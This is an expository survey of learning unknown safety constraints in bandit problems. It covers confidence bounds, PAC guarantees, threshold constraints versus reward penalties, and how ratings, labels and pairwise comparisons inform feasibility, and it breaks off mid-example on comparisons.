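# Learning Unknown Safety Constraints by Querying Feedback in Constrained Bandits

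## The problem, its terms and the guarantee

In a bandit problem, a learner faces several actions, knows too little about them to choose well, and learns more by trying them. Each trial gives one noisy measurement. The actions are called arms, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In the constrained version, a good arm must have a high reward and also keep a second quantity, such as toxicity, risk or discomfort, below a limit. Often nobody can write down how that second quantity depends on the arm, so the learner has to run a test, collect a rating or ask a person, and every such request takes time or money. The theory covers which requests to make, how many any method needs, and what the learner can justifiably claim from the answers about the arm it finally picks.

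*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a manufacturer who wants to make the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can easily calculate the calories from the recipe, but has to bake the cookie and give it to people to find out whether they like it. Because these trials are expensive, the manufacturer wants to find the best acceptable recipe with as few of them as possible.

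Each recipe is an arm, and a vector x of d numbers, its features, describes it: grams of sugar, grams of butter and so on. The reward is the quantity to maximise, here the calorie count with a minus sign. The constraint value is the quantity that must stay low. Approval must be high, so it needs turning round: the constraint value of a recipe is the share of customers who dislike it, and the threshold τ is 5%. An arm whose constraint value is at most τ is feasible, or safe, and the distance between its constraint value and τ is its safety gap. One tasting is a query. The answer to it is noisy, since a single customer says yes or no while the constraint value is a proportion of all customers. (A manufacturer could also ask which of two cookies a customer likes better, but such comparisons leave other things open.)

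### The formal problem

Lindner and colleagues take both quantities to be linear in the features. The reward is θᵀx and the constraint value is φᵀx, where θ and φ are vectors of d weights. The learner has a finite set of arms and must find

x* = the arm with the largest θᵀx among the arms with φᵀx ≤ τ.

Querying arm x returns φᵀx + η, where the noise η has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, so large errors are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution. The task is called best feasible arm identification because only the arm that the learner names at the end counts, unlike in the older goal of low regret, which adds up the reward lost on every pull.

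Linearity makes the problem manageable. A thousand recipes built from five ingredients have a thousand constraint values but only five unknown weights, so tasting one recipe also gives information about the others. The threshold τ can also be treated as a weight. If every x gets an extra feature equal to 1, and φ gets an extra weight of −τ, the constraint becomes φᵀx ≤ 0. This works even if the learner doesn't know τ, which is then one more weight to estimate.

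In the cookie problem, the learner knows θ and is uncertain only about feasibility. This makes many queries unnecessary, because once the manufacturer has shown one recipe to be acceptable, it can rule out every recipe with more calories without tasting any of them. In many applications, θ is also unknown. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner who sees a noisy reward and a noisy value for each of several constraints at each query. One of its examples is a bidder who chooses among auction strategies under a budget without knowing what a strategy will earn or whether it will stay within the limits.

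In drug discovery, chemists measure potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments, so a learner can run one without running the others. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, therefore let the learner choose both an arm and a test to run on it. When reward and constraint are both unknown, the learner can discard an arm by proving it infeasible or by proving it worse than some feasible arm, and which of these takes fewer tests varies from arm to arm.

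### Estimating a constraint value

Suppose the learner has queried arms x₁, …, xₙ and received answers y₁, …, yₙ. Least squares chooses the weights φ̂ that make the squared differences between φ̂ᵀxᵢ and yᵢ as small as possible in total. The solution uses the design matrix

A = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ,

and reads φ̂ = A⁻¹(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ), provided the queries cover all d directions so that A has an inverse. Putting yᵢ = φᵀxᵢ + ηᵢ into this formula shows where the error comes from:

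φ̂ᵀx − φᵀx = xᵀA⁻¹(x₁η₁ + … + xₙηₙ).

If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the variance of this error is xᵀA⁻¹x, and its square root is usually written ‖x‖_{A⁻¹}. The variance doesn't depend on the answers, so a learner can calculate how precise its estimate of any arm will be before making any queries. It can therefore choose the design λ, the proportions of its queries, to reduce the uncertainties that matter.

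Querying some arms can also tell the learner about arms it has not queried. Suppose there are two features and three arms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the learner queries each of the first two n times. Then A is n times the identity matrix, and the variance is 1/n for each queried arm and 2/n for (1, 1). If the learner had queried only (1, 0), it could not have estimated the values of the other two arms.

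From the variance to an interval takes one more step. For one arm, sub-Gaussian noise with unit scale gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−w²/(2xᵀA⁻¹x)) that the error exceeds w. With K arms, the probability that any of the K estimates is off by that much is at most K times larger. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for w gives intervals that contain the true constraint values of all K arms at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

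φ̂ᵀx ± √(2 ln(2K/δ)) · √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

If three arms share no features, xᵀA⁻¹x = 1/n for an arm queried n times. For δ = 0.05, the half-width is √(2 ln(120)/n), which falls to 0.2 after about 240 queries of that arm and to 0.1 after about 960.

The learner can call an arm feasible when the upper end of its interval is at most τ, and infeasible when the lower end is above τ. The estimate may be off by a full half-width in the wrong direction, so the learner is certain to reach a verdict only once the half-width is at most half the safety gap. In the cookie example, a yes-or-no answer has noise of scale at most 1/2, which cuts the number of queries to a quarter, but the gaps are small. If 1% of customers dislike a recipe and the limit is 5%, the formula gives about 6,000 tasters for that recipe. Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries in any application, so if 3% dislike it, the formula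 gives about 24,000. Intervals that exploit the low variance of rare complaints would need fewer.

### When earlier answers steer later queries

The interval above assumes that the learner fixed its list of queries in advance. A sensible learner would almost always choose queries based on earlier answers, so that it can drop hopeless recipes and concentrate on doubtful ones. The calculation no longer holds when queries are chosen this way.

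If a manufacturer gives every recipe to ten customers and then abandons those that did badly, a decent recipe with unlucky first tasters keeps its bad estimate, while a recipe with lucky first tasters gets further trials that correct the error. The estimates of abandoned recipes are therefore too pessimistic on average, even though each customer answered honestly. Formally, the design matrix A now depends on past noise, so the error is no longer a sum of independent terms with fixed weights. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) identify these correlations between data points as the main difficulty in the analysis. A learner who checks after each answer whether it may stop also needs confidence intervals that hold at every check simultaneously, because a 5% risk of error at each check soon adds up.

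Their solution is to measure the accumulated noise S = x₁η₁ + … + xₙηₙ against the design matrix A that the learner's queries produced. For any fixed direction u, exp(uᵀS − ½uᵀAu) has an expected value of at most 1 at every step, however the learner picks its next query, because the next noise term still has mean zero given everything so far. Averaging over all directions with Gaussian weights gives a single quantity that depends on S and the determinant of the design matrix. This quantity is non-negative and its expected value is also at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Considering the first step at which the bound could fail then extends the result to all steps at once.

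The confidence set that follows, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give it, is an ellipsoid around the estimate. Let V = ρI + A, where ρ is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible and slightly shrinks the estimate φ̂. Let R be the scale of the noise and S₀ a known upper limit on the length of φ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

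√((φ̂ − φ)ᵀV(φ̂ − φ)) ≤ R·√(2 ln(det(V)^½ / (δ·det(ρI)^½))) + S₀√ρ.

Multiplying the right-hand side by √(xᵀV⁻¹x) gives the half-width for arm x. The logarithm of the determinant grows roughly in proportion to d times the logarithm of the number of queries. Lindner and colleagues state that the interval is wider by a factor of √d than it would be with fixed queries, so reaching the same width takes d times as many queries. The loss is smaller for arms that share no features. In the three-arm example, the interval that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive for that case has a half-width of about 0.25 after 240 queries of one arm, and reaches 0.2 after about 380.

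Some of this loss is probably unavoidable. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on the width of any confidence interval for a single linear combination of the weights that stays valid under adaptive data collection. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) discusses a related result that when the learner may adapt arbitrarily, no estimator can recover even one weight with precision independent of the dimension d, though a routine calculation gives such precision when the queries are fixed. These results are worst cases over all ways of adapting, and a learner that changes its plan only occasionally may lose much less. One way to exploit this is to fix the queries in batches and compute each interval from the latest batch alone, which restores the narrower formula but discards earlier answers.

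### The (ε, δ) guarantee

An algorithm for this problem consists of a rule for choosing the next query, a rule for stopping and a rule for naming an arm. Camilleri and colleagues state what it should achieve as follows. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if on every problem instance the arm x̂ that it returns satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ, both

θᵀx̂ ≥ θᵀx* − ε and φᵀx̂ ≤ τ + ε.

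With several constraints, the second inequality must hold for each. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact version, in which the algorithm must return the best feasible arm. The probability is over the noise in the answers and any random choices the algorithm makes. The guarantee holds for every θ and φ that the assumptions allow, including those chosen to make the task hard, and not just on average over likely problems. Using a single ε for both inequalities is a convenience. A designer could set a separate tolerance for each, since calories and complaints have different units.

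Researchers pose the task in two forms. Under fixed confidence, the user sets δ, the algorithm determines when to stop, and the aim is to keep the number of queries N small. Under fixed budget, the user sets N, and the aim is to make the probability of a wrong answer small. The interval formula links the two. In the three-arm example, with 120 queries of each arm, the bound on the chance of any estimation error above 0.2 is 54%, which is almost no guarantee. With 240 queries of each arm, the chance is at most about 5%, and with 480 it is at most about 0.04%. Under fixed budget, the user cannot know beforehand whether N is large enough, because that depends on safety gaps that have not yet been measured.

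If a learner exhausts its query budget, Lindner and colleagues suggest returning the best arm whose interval lies wholly on the safe side of the threshold. If the intervals are valid, that arm is feasible with probability at least 1 − δ, though it may not be the best feasible arm. They also tried much narrower, hand-tuned intervals, which required far fewer queries in their experiments but are not covered by the proof.

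### An arm exactly on the threshold

Suppose that exactly 5% of customers dislike the leanest recipe. The recipe is feasible because the constraint allows values equal to τ. To confirm this, however, the manufacturer would have to rule out 5.1%, 5.01%, 5.001% and so on. Telling apart two values that differ by g takes on the order of 1/g² queries, so no finite number is enough for every g. The interval narrows but always contains 5%, so an exact algorithm that must decide whether this recipe is feasible will never stop.

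Papers usually exclude this case by assumption. Cai and Kandasamy assume that no constraint value equals the threshold. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2022), in *Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification*, put an upper limit on the variance of an arm's reward and assume that the best feasible arm's variance is strictly below it. In an appendix, they describe how a learner could do without this assumption if it knew in advance how close to the threshold the other arms with high rewards can come, but a learner that does not know the constraint will seldom know this. For example, if the manufacturer knew that no infeasible competitor had a dislike rate between 5% and 5.5%, it could accept a recipe as soon as the upper end of the recipe's interval fell below 5.5%.

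Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties are not, and they are almost as hard to resolve. Under the formula above, a recipe that 4.9% of customers dislike would need nearly ten million tasters. The difficulty disappears when the arm is irrelevant. If the manufacturer already has a feasible recipe with fewer calories, it doesn't need to find out whether more than 5% of customers dislike the other one.

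A positive tolerance ε removes the problem for the remaining arms by letting the algorithm return any arm whose interval ends at or below τ + ε. Once the half-width shrinks to ε/2, every feasible arm passes this test, including one exactly at the threshold. The upper bound on the number of queries then depends on ε instead of the unknown gaps.

### What the tolerance gives away, and how to get it back

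The (ε, δ) guarantee allows the returned arm to violate the constraint by up to ε. An infeasible arm can look attractive because arms just beyond the threshold often have a higher reward than any arm within it. Such a violation hardly matters when trading calories against taste, but it might matter for toxicity if regulators chose the threshold because harm begins there.

The repair is simple. Run the same algorithm with the threshold τ − ε in place of τ. Its guarantee now says that the constraint value of the returned arm is at most (τ − ε) + ε = τ, so the arm really is feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. What changes is the competition. The reward guarantee compares x̂ with the best arm whose constraint value is at most τ − ε, and says nothing about better arms that are feasible by a smaller margin. Three invented recipes show the effect, with a limit of 5%, a tolerance of one percentage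 point on dislikes and a tolerance of five on calories:

| Recipe | Calories | Customers who dislike it | May the algorithm return it at τ = 5%? | May it return it at τ − ε = 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 90 | 5.8% | Yes, though infeasible | No |
| Medium | 120 | 4.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Rich | 180 | 2.0% | No | Yes |

Medium is the right answer. With the original threshold, the algorithm can return Lean and still meet the guarantee. Tightening the threshold rules out Lean but still allows Rich, which has 60 calories more than necessary. This loss has no general limit because it depends on how good the arms near the threshold are. Camilleri and colleagues use the same comparison in their analysis, measuring an arm against the best arm with a safety gap of at least ε. A smaller ε brings more arms into the comparison, which makes the guarantee stronger, but certifying those arms takes more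 queries.

### No feasible arm

If no recipe had a dislike rate of 4% or less, the tightened problem would have no solution, even if the original problem had one. The original may also lack a solution, because the manufacturer's list may not include a cookie that pleases 95% of customers. In that case, the best feasible arm x*, which both Lindner and colleagues and Camilleri and colleagues use to define success, would not exist.

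A complete definition has to allow the answer that no arm is feasible. Cai and Kandasamy number their arms from 1 to K and let the algorithm answer K + 1 in that case. Hou and colleagues have the algorithm output a flag that reports whether a feasible arm exists. With probability at least 1 − δ, the flag must be correct and, if a feasible arm exists, the algorithm must also return the best one.

In *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) treat whether a feasible action exists as a problem of its own. They write that every earlier method for constrained bandits assumes that one does. This is fair to the linear methods above but too sweeping overall, since Hou and colleagues had dealt with the infeasible case two years earlier. The assumption is also strange to make without a check, because the learner supposedly knows too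 little about the constraint to tell whether any particular arm is feasible, yet knows that at least one is.

The difficulty of the test by Gangrade and colleagues depends on a number Γ. An arm's margin is the smallest value of τ − φᵀx over all the constraints, and Γ is the largest margin over all arms. It is positive when some arm strictly satisfies every constraint and negative when no arm is feasible. The test needs on the order of d²/Γ² queries, up to logarithmic factors. Gangrade and colleagues also prove that on the hardest feasible problems, any reliable test needs at least on the order of d/Γ² queries.

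Showing that a feasible arm exists is often easier than showing that none does, because one good arm is enough to prove feasibility, while proving infeasibility requires ruling out every arm. With a single constraint, no shared features and δ approaching zero, the necessary number of queries is about 2 ln(1/δ)/Γ² in the feasible case. In the infeasible case it is the sum of 2 ln(1/δ)/gap² over all the arms, so twenty recipes that all miss the limit by the same distance require twenty times as many queries as one. Gangrade and colleagues point out that the figure for the feasible case is too low at ordinary values of δ, because the learner still has to search for the one good arm among K, which can take on the order of K/Γ² queries.

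Even so, testing feasibility usually takes far fewer queries than finding the best feasible arm. Γ depends on the safest arm, which may be far from the threshold, like a plain biscuit that almost nobody minds. The best arm tends to lie near the threshold, where the gaps are small. But if the safest arm lies exactly on the threshold, then Γ = 0 and the test never ends, for the same reason as before.

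### Three requirements under one name

The guarantee so far limits only the arm that the learner returns. This suits a manufacturer who pays tasters to eat bad cookies. It also suits the car maker in Lindner and colleagues' second example, who evaluates driving controllers in a simulator. An unsafe controller does no harm there, and the constraint has to hold only once the car is on the road.

When a clinic tests doses on patients, however, each query exposes a patient to a dose that may be unsafe. Safe exploration requires that every action the learner tries be feasible, again with high probability. This rules out many of the most informative queries. Before the first answer, the learner also has no way to know which actions are safe, so some methods require a seed set of actions already known to be safe.

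A weaker requirement is that the constraint hold on average, either over the whole run or over a random choice among arms. Suppose the manufacturer sells two recipes in equal numbers, one disliked by 2% of customers and the other by 8%. The average is 5%, which meets the limit, but the second recipe exceeds it every day. Averaging is natural for a budget of money or energy, since a day under budget offsets a day over it. It is a poor fit when the harm falls on particular people, because giving some patients a tolerable dose does not help those who received an intolerable one.

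A learner who keeps every action feasible also meets the limit on average over the run, but one who meets it on average may still take infeasible actions, as the two recipes show. Neither requirement ensures that the learner finds the best feasible arm, which is a third requirement. Under all three, the constraint value φᵀx is a mean over noisy answers. Even a recipe that meets the 5% limit every time it is used can still disappoint one customer in twenty, and a drug with an acceptable mean effect can affect some patients badly. When the spread of outcomes is the concern, the constraint has to limit that spread, which is why Hou and colleagues put their threshold on the variance.

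## Why learn a constraint instead of a penalty in the reward

A designer who cares about safety doesn't have to impose a threshold. The usual alternative is to subtract the constraint value, or cost, from the reward and choose the arm with the highest

θᵀx − λφᵀx.

The penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much reward the learner will give up to avoid one unit of cost. The designer tries several values until the chosen arm is safe enough. The penalty turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single quantity to maximise, but it works only if some λ makes the learner choose the best feasible arm, and sometimes none does.

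### Three arms that defeat every λ

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and there are three arms:

| Arm | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

B is the best feasible arm, since C exceeds the limit and A has zero reward. With penalty weight λ, A scores 0, B scores 1 − 0.5λ and C scores 4 − λ. B scores at least as high as C only if λ is at least 6, and at least as high as A only if λ is at most 2, so no λ makes the penalised learner pick B. Below 4 it picks C, which is infeasible, and above 4 it picks A, which is feasible but has a lower reward than B.

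On a graph of reward against cost, the straight line from A to C passes through a reward of 2 at a cost of 0.5, and B lies below it. A weighted sum can only find arms on the upper edge of the region that such lines enclose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen with a continuous range of choices. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. But the weighted sum cos x + c·sin x is smallest at π/2 when c is below 1 and at 0 when c is above 1, so no c gives π/6. They also show that the right weight does recover the constrained solution if the objective and constraint are both convex, but this is not guaranteed for a finite list of recipes or controllers.

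A different penalty, λ·max(0, φᵀx − τ), applies only to the excess over the threshold. A then scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 4 − 0.5λ, so B wins for every λ above 6. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. But if an arm earned as much as C and exceeded the threshold by only 0.01, λ would have to be above 300 for B to win. The learner also has to find out which arms exceed τ, which it would have to learn for the constraint anyway.

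When costs build up over a sequence of actions, a penalty on cost above the limit only makes sense if the learner tracks the running total. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the agent performed well and met its constraint only when it had both the penalty and a record of accumulated cost. Making the penalty infinite turns it back into a constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the running total exceeds the limit.

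### Randomising between arms

One reply to the three-arm example is that B is the wrong target. A learner that picks A or C with equal probability earns 2 on average, twice as much as B, at an average cost of exactly 0.5. If every mixture of arms is allowed, the achievable pairs of average cost and average reward fill the gap below the line from A to C.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) study this version in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*. In each round, their learner chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each arm, and the limit applies to the policy's expected cost instead of the cost of the arm it pulls. They show that with one constraint, an optimal policy exists that uses at most two arms, and with m constraints, at most m + 1. They describe their requirement as more relaxed than a limit on every action, so they expect it to yield more reward.

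Even then, λ alone doesn't determine the right mixture. At λ = 4, A, C and every mixture of them score 0, so the learner still needs the threshold to settle on half and half. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from sequential decision-making in which no linear combination of rewards leads to the desired policy. Its remedy is to keep updating λ while the policy runs. In the three-arm case, λ would rise above 4 after the learner played C and fall below 4 after it played A, so the learner would alternate between them.

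The coin toss uses an infeasible arm half the time. Whether this matters depends on how cost turns into harm. Suppose the cost is the probability of an accident on a trip, and the car chooses its controller by a new coin toss before each trip. Every passenger then faces the average risk, and the expected number of accidents is the same as with B. With drug doses, the harm falls on the patients who get C.

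Budgets and some fairness rules make sense only as averages, and *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) lists both among the uses of cumulative limits. For example, a rule that each group should receive a certain share of the jobs does not constrain any single assignment. But an average limit doesn't help when the learner has to choose one arm to use permanently. Two car controllers can meet a limit on average even if one of them is infeasible. A car maker that chooses between them with a single coin toss and installs the winner in every car has an even chance of selling the infeasible one.

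### The driving simulator

A penalty's weight also has to suit the task. Lindner and colleagues studied what happens when the task changes, using a simulated car that shares a three-lane highway with another car on a fixed path. Each controller is a list of 20 steering and acceleration commands.

In the base scenario, the reward measures only how close the car stays to a target speed of 0.4. The other driving rules go into the constraint value, a weighted sum of six features that is added up over the drive and may not exceed 1. The weights are 0.8 for closeness to other cars, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 for leaving the street, 0.3 for exceeding a speed of 0.6, 0.05 for straying from the centre of a lane and 0.02 for poor alignment with the street. Two other scenarios use the same weights and threshold. In one, the goal is to pull over to the right-hand lane, and the reward measures the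 car's distance from the centre of that lane. In the other, the goal is still to hold the target speed, but three vehicles block the road.

For each scenario, Lindner and colleagues searched for the best controller under the penalised reward, at many values of λ, and under the constraint. The λ that gave the best feasible result was different in each of the three scenarios. A penalty suited to the base scenario was too strong for the new goal, and the car failed to pull over. On the blocked road, the same penalty was too weak, and the car tried to squeeze between the vehicles to keep up its speed. With the constraint, which needed no retuning, the car pulled over safely in the new-goal scenario and stopped before the blockage on the blocked road.

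Tuning λ separately for each scenario did not close the gap either. In all three, the controller produced by the smallest λ that gave a feasible one still earned less reward than the constrained solution. Similarly, in the three-arm example, once λ is high enough to rule out C, the learner falls all the way back to A. A finer search over λ might have narrowed the difference in the simulator. The search for controllers was also approximate, sampling command lists at random and refining the best ones, and this may account for part of the difference.

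Changing the units of the reward can make a fixed λ select the wrong option. If B's reward rises from 1 to 3, any λ between 2 and 6 selects B, so the designer might choose 4. If a new task multiplies all rewards by ten, C scores 40 − 4 = 36 and B scores 30 − 2 = 28, so the learner chooses C and breaks the limit. If the new task divides them by ten, B scores 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 and the learner chooses A. The constraint selects B in all three cases. In the simulator, the rewards for speed and lane position have different units, so there was little reason to expect one λ to work for both.

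Ramirez and colleagues found that choosing the penalty weight λ can be laborious even for a single task. They trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. Fourteen produced an average of 54% or less, and the other six produced 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target met the constraint with 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusts λ during training reached 84% accuracy with the average at the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

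### Does the constraint transfer?

The simulator results support only a limited version of the claim that constraints transfer better. They cover three scenarios, and Lindner and colleagues designed the features, weights and changes themselves. They also gave both methods the true φ, so the comparison tests how well each format transfers when the learner has made no errors, and leaves out the many queries needed to learn φ.

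The constraint also has weights that trade off one kind of bad driving against another. One step of driving backwards counts as much as ten of straying from a lane. Straddling two lanes for the whole drive adds at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, so a car that broke no other rule would stay within the limit. A single step at zero distance from another car adds about 1.08, which exceeds the limit by itself. Somebody had to choose these weights, and they could be wrong for a city street just as λ was wrong for the blocked road.

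Later work gives the claim better theoretical support. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that when two tasks share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that makes the right policy optimal in both. For example, suppose the average cost of playing arms A and C is limited to 0.5, and C earns 4 in one task and 8 in the other. The best policy in both tasks is to play each arm half the time. A penalised learner will mix the arms only if they tie, which requires a penalty on C of 4 in the first task and 8 in the second.

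Their own method starts from demonstrations that are all safe, though the demonstrators may have had different goals. Because the costs are linear and the limits apply to averages, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, so the learner can search these mixtures for the best one for a new task. In grid worlds and a driving simulation, the learned constraints kept behavior safe when transferred, while methods that inferred a reward often produced unsafe behavior. This confirmation is useful but not fully independent, since the two papers share four authors.

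*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post about a 2024 paper, argues for penalties. It reports that for a broad class of constraints, inferring a constraint from expert behaviour is equivalent to inferring a correction to the reward, and that inferring the correction, the simpler method, did as well as or better than explicit constraint learning on simulated robots. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and finds a trade-off. Its bound on the number of samples is lower for reward corrections, by a factor that reaches 100 when the discount on future rewards is 0.9, though the true difference could be smaller because both figures are upper bounds. In a new environment, however, a higher reward for a dangerous action can cancel the correction, while learned costs still protect where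 the dangerous situations in the old and new environments overlap.

A poorly learned constraint does not transfer well. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers learned constraints on a simulated four-legged robot and imposed them on a robot with two disabled legs and on another with a different body and goal. Constraints from the main method let the new robots reach expert performance. Constraints from two simpler methods were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without constraints. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports that a learner that could not separate the constraint from the original task failed or broke the rules more often in new surroundings.

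Rewards and constraints are hard to separate when the only evidence is behaviour, because several combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). For example, a driver who never takes a certain road may consider it dangerous or merely slow. Asking whether the road is safe removes this ambiguity, which favours the query-based approach.

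Penalties can transfer too. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), an agent learned penalties for certain squares and actions from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved to a grid of the same size with a different layout. It learned faster and performed better there than an agent that started from scratch, even though both received 50 demonstrations on the new grid. Changing the layout is an easier test than changing the goal, because the size of the penalties relative to the reward can stay the same.

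### When a trade-off is what people want

A threshold treats everything on one side of it alike. If the limit is 5%, a cookie that 5.1% of customers dislike is unacceptable even if it has half the calories of one that 4.9% dislike. Few manufacturers would choose that way. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often more natural for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. One of the rules in the driving simulator is to "usually drive in a lane", which suggests a preference. It is sensible for a driver to cross a lane marking to give a cyclist more room.

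With a known λ, the learner also avoids some of the difficulty of thresholds because it only has to find the arm with the highest combined score. The number of queries then depends on the differences between scores instead of the safety gaps. An arm exactly on the threshold can keep an exact constrained algorithm running forever, but with a penalty, its position on the threshold adds no difficulty. Arms with nearly equal scores are still hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm as long as λ expresses what people want.

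When the limit is a genuine requirement, a threshold has an advantage over a penalty regardless of geometry or transfer, because it has the same units as the cost. An outsider can check whether the chosen arm meets it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering the penalty weight λ relaxes the requirement just as effectively but can look like routine tuning.

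## What ratings, safe-or-unsafe labels and comparisons reveal

To enforce a threshold τ, a learner has to find out whether an arm's cost φᵀx is above or below it. People can help by scoring an arm, labeling it safe or unsafe, judging which of two arms is safer, or pushing a robot away from danger. For each kind of feedback, an observation model gives the probability of each possible response given φ and τ. The model determines how fast the learner's estimates improve, and whether there are things it can't learn from any number of responses.

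### Numerical ratings

Numerical ratings are the noisy measurements φᵀx + η assumed so far. If the learner knows the threshold τ, enough ratings will show whether an arm is feasible, unless the arm is exactly on the threshold. The cookie tasters' yes-or-no answers also count as ratings, because an answer coded as 0 or 1 has mean φᵀx for the recipe x.

Ratings work less well for subjective qualities such as comfort. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) describes people's scores on absolute scales as noisy, expensive to collect and poorly calibrated from one person to the next. If a rater adds an unknown personal constant b to every score, the learner can remove it by subtracting one of the rater's scores from another, but this leaves only the difference between two costs.

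### Safe-or-unsafe labels

With an absolute label, a person answers the question "is this arm safe?" directly. The usual model is

P("safe") = σ(τ − φᵀx), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The link function σ is logistic, and m = τ − φᵀx is the arm's margin, which is positive for a feasible arm and negative for an infeasible one. An arm gets the label "safe" 50% of the time when it is exactly at the threshold, 88% of the time at a margin of 2, and 98% of the time at a margin of 4. In the cookie example, by contrast, only one customer in twenty complains about a recipe exactly at the limit.

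A feasible arm whose cost is below the threshold τ gets the label "safe" more than half the time, so a large enough majority of labels classifies the arm correctly. The learner doesn't need to know τ or how noisy the labels are. But each labeller applies their own threshold. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) models users who share one cost function but tolerate different amounts of cost. If half of them have a limit of 0 and the other half a limit of 4, an arm with a cost of 2 gets evenly split labels, even though no user has a limit of 2.

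Ordinal labels extend the idea to several ordered grades, such as comfortable, tolerable, risky and dangerous. For each boundary b between two adjacent grades, the probability of a grade on the safer side is σ(b − φᵀx). If the boundary between "tolerable" and "risky" is τ, the grade gives the absolute label and also distinguishes levels within "safe" and within "unsafe".

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) tunes the controller of a four-legged robot using comparisons and two grades, safe and unsafe. It defines an unsafe action as one whose overall utility falls below a cut-off, so a comparison of performance also gives information about safety. When reward and cost are separate quantities, such as a cookie's calories and the complaints it draws, comparing rewards does not help to predict cost, and the learner has to ask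 which arm is safer.

### Comparisons

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person judges x safer than x′ is

P(x safer than x′) = σ(φᵀx′ − φᵀx).

Comparisons can be easier to obtain than direct assessments. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* that crowd workers often compare two items faster and more accurately than they label them one at a time. They also give an example from materials science, where experts can compare two candidate materials without synthesising them, as measurement would require. Comparisons also cancel any constant that a rater adds to every score, since it shifts both arms equally.

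A safe-or-unsafe label is equivalent to a comparison with an imaginary arm whose cost is exactly τ, because using that arm as x′ turns the comparison formula into σ(τ − φᵀx), the formula for a label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses this equivalence to train one cost model on both labels and comparisons. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, alongside separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

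If the learner again treats τ as an extra weight, a label measures the d + 1 weights along the vector (−x, 1), and a comparison measures them along (x′ − x, 0). The last entry of the comparison vector is zero because comparisons don't depend on τ. One logistic regression can fit both kinds of feedback if people's answers are equally noisy in both tasks. Cosner and colleagues allowed the noise to differ by fixing a separate noise scale for each task in advance.

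### Why comparisons alone can leave feasibility undetermined

Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and three arms have one of two possible sets of costs:

| | Cost of arm 1 | Cost of arm 2 | Cost of arm 3 | P(1 judged safer than 2) | P(1 judged safer than 3) | Feasible arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost case | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 55% | 60% | All |
| High-cost case | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 55% | 60% | None |

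The costs in the high-cost case are all 0.5 higher, so the difference between any two costs is the same in both cases, and so is the probability of each answer. Each possible record of questions and answers therefore has the same probability in both cases, even if the learner uses earlier answers to choose its next pair.

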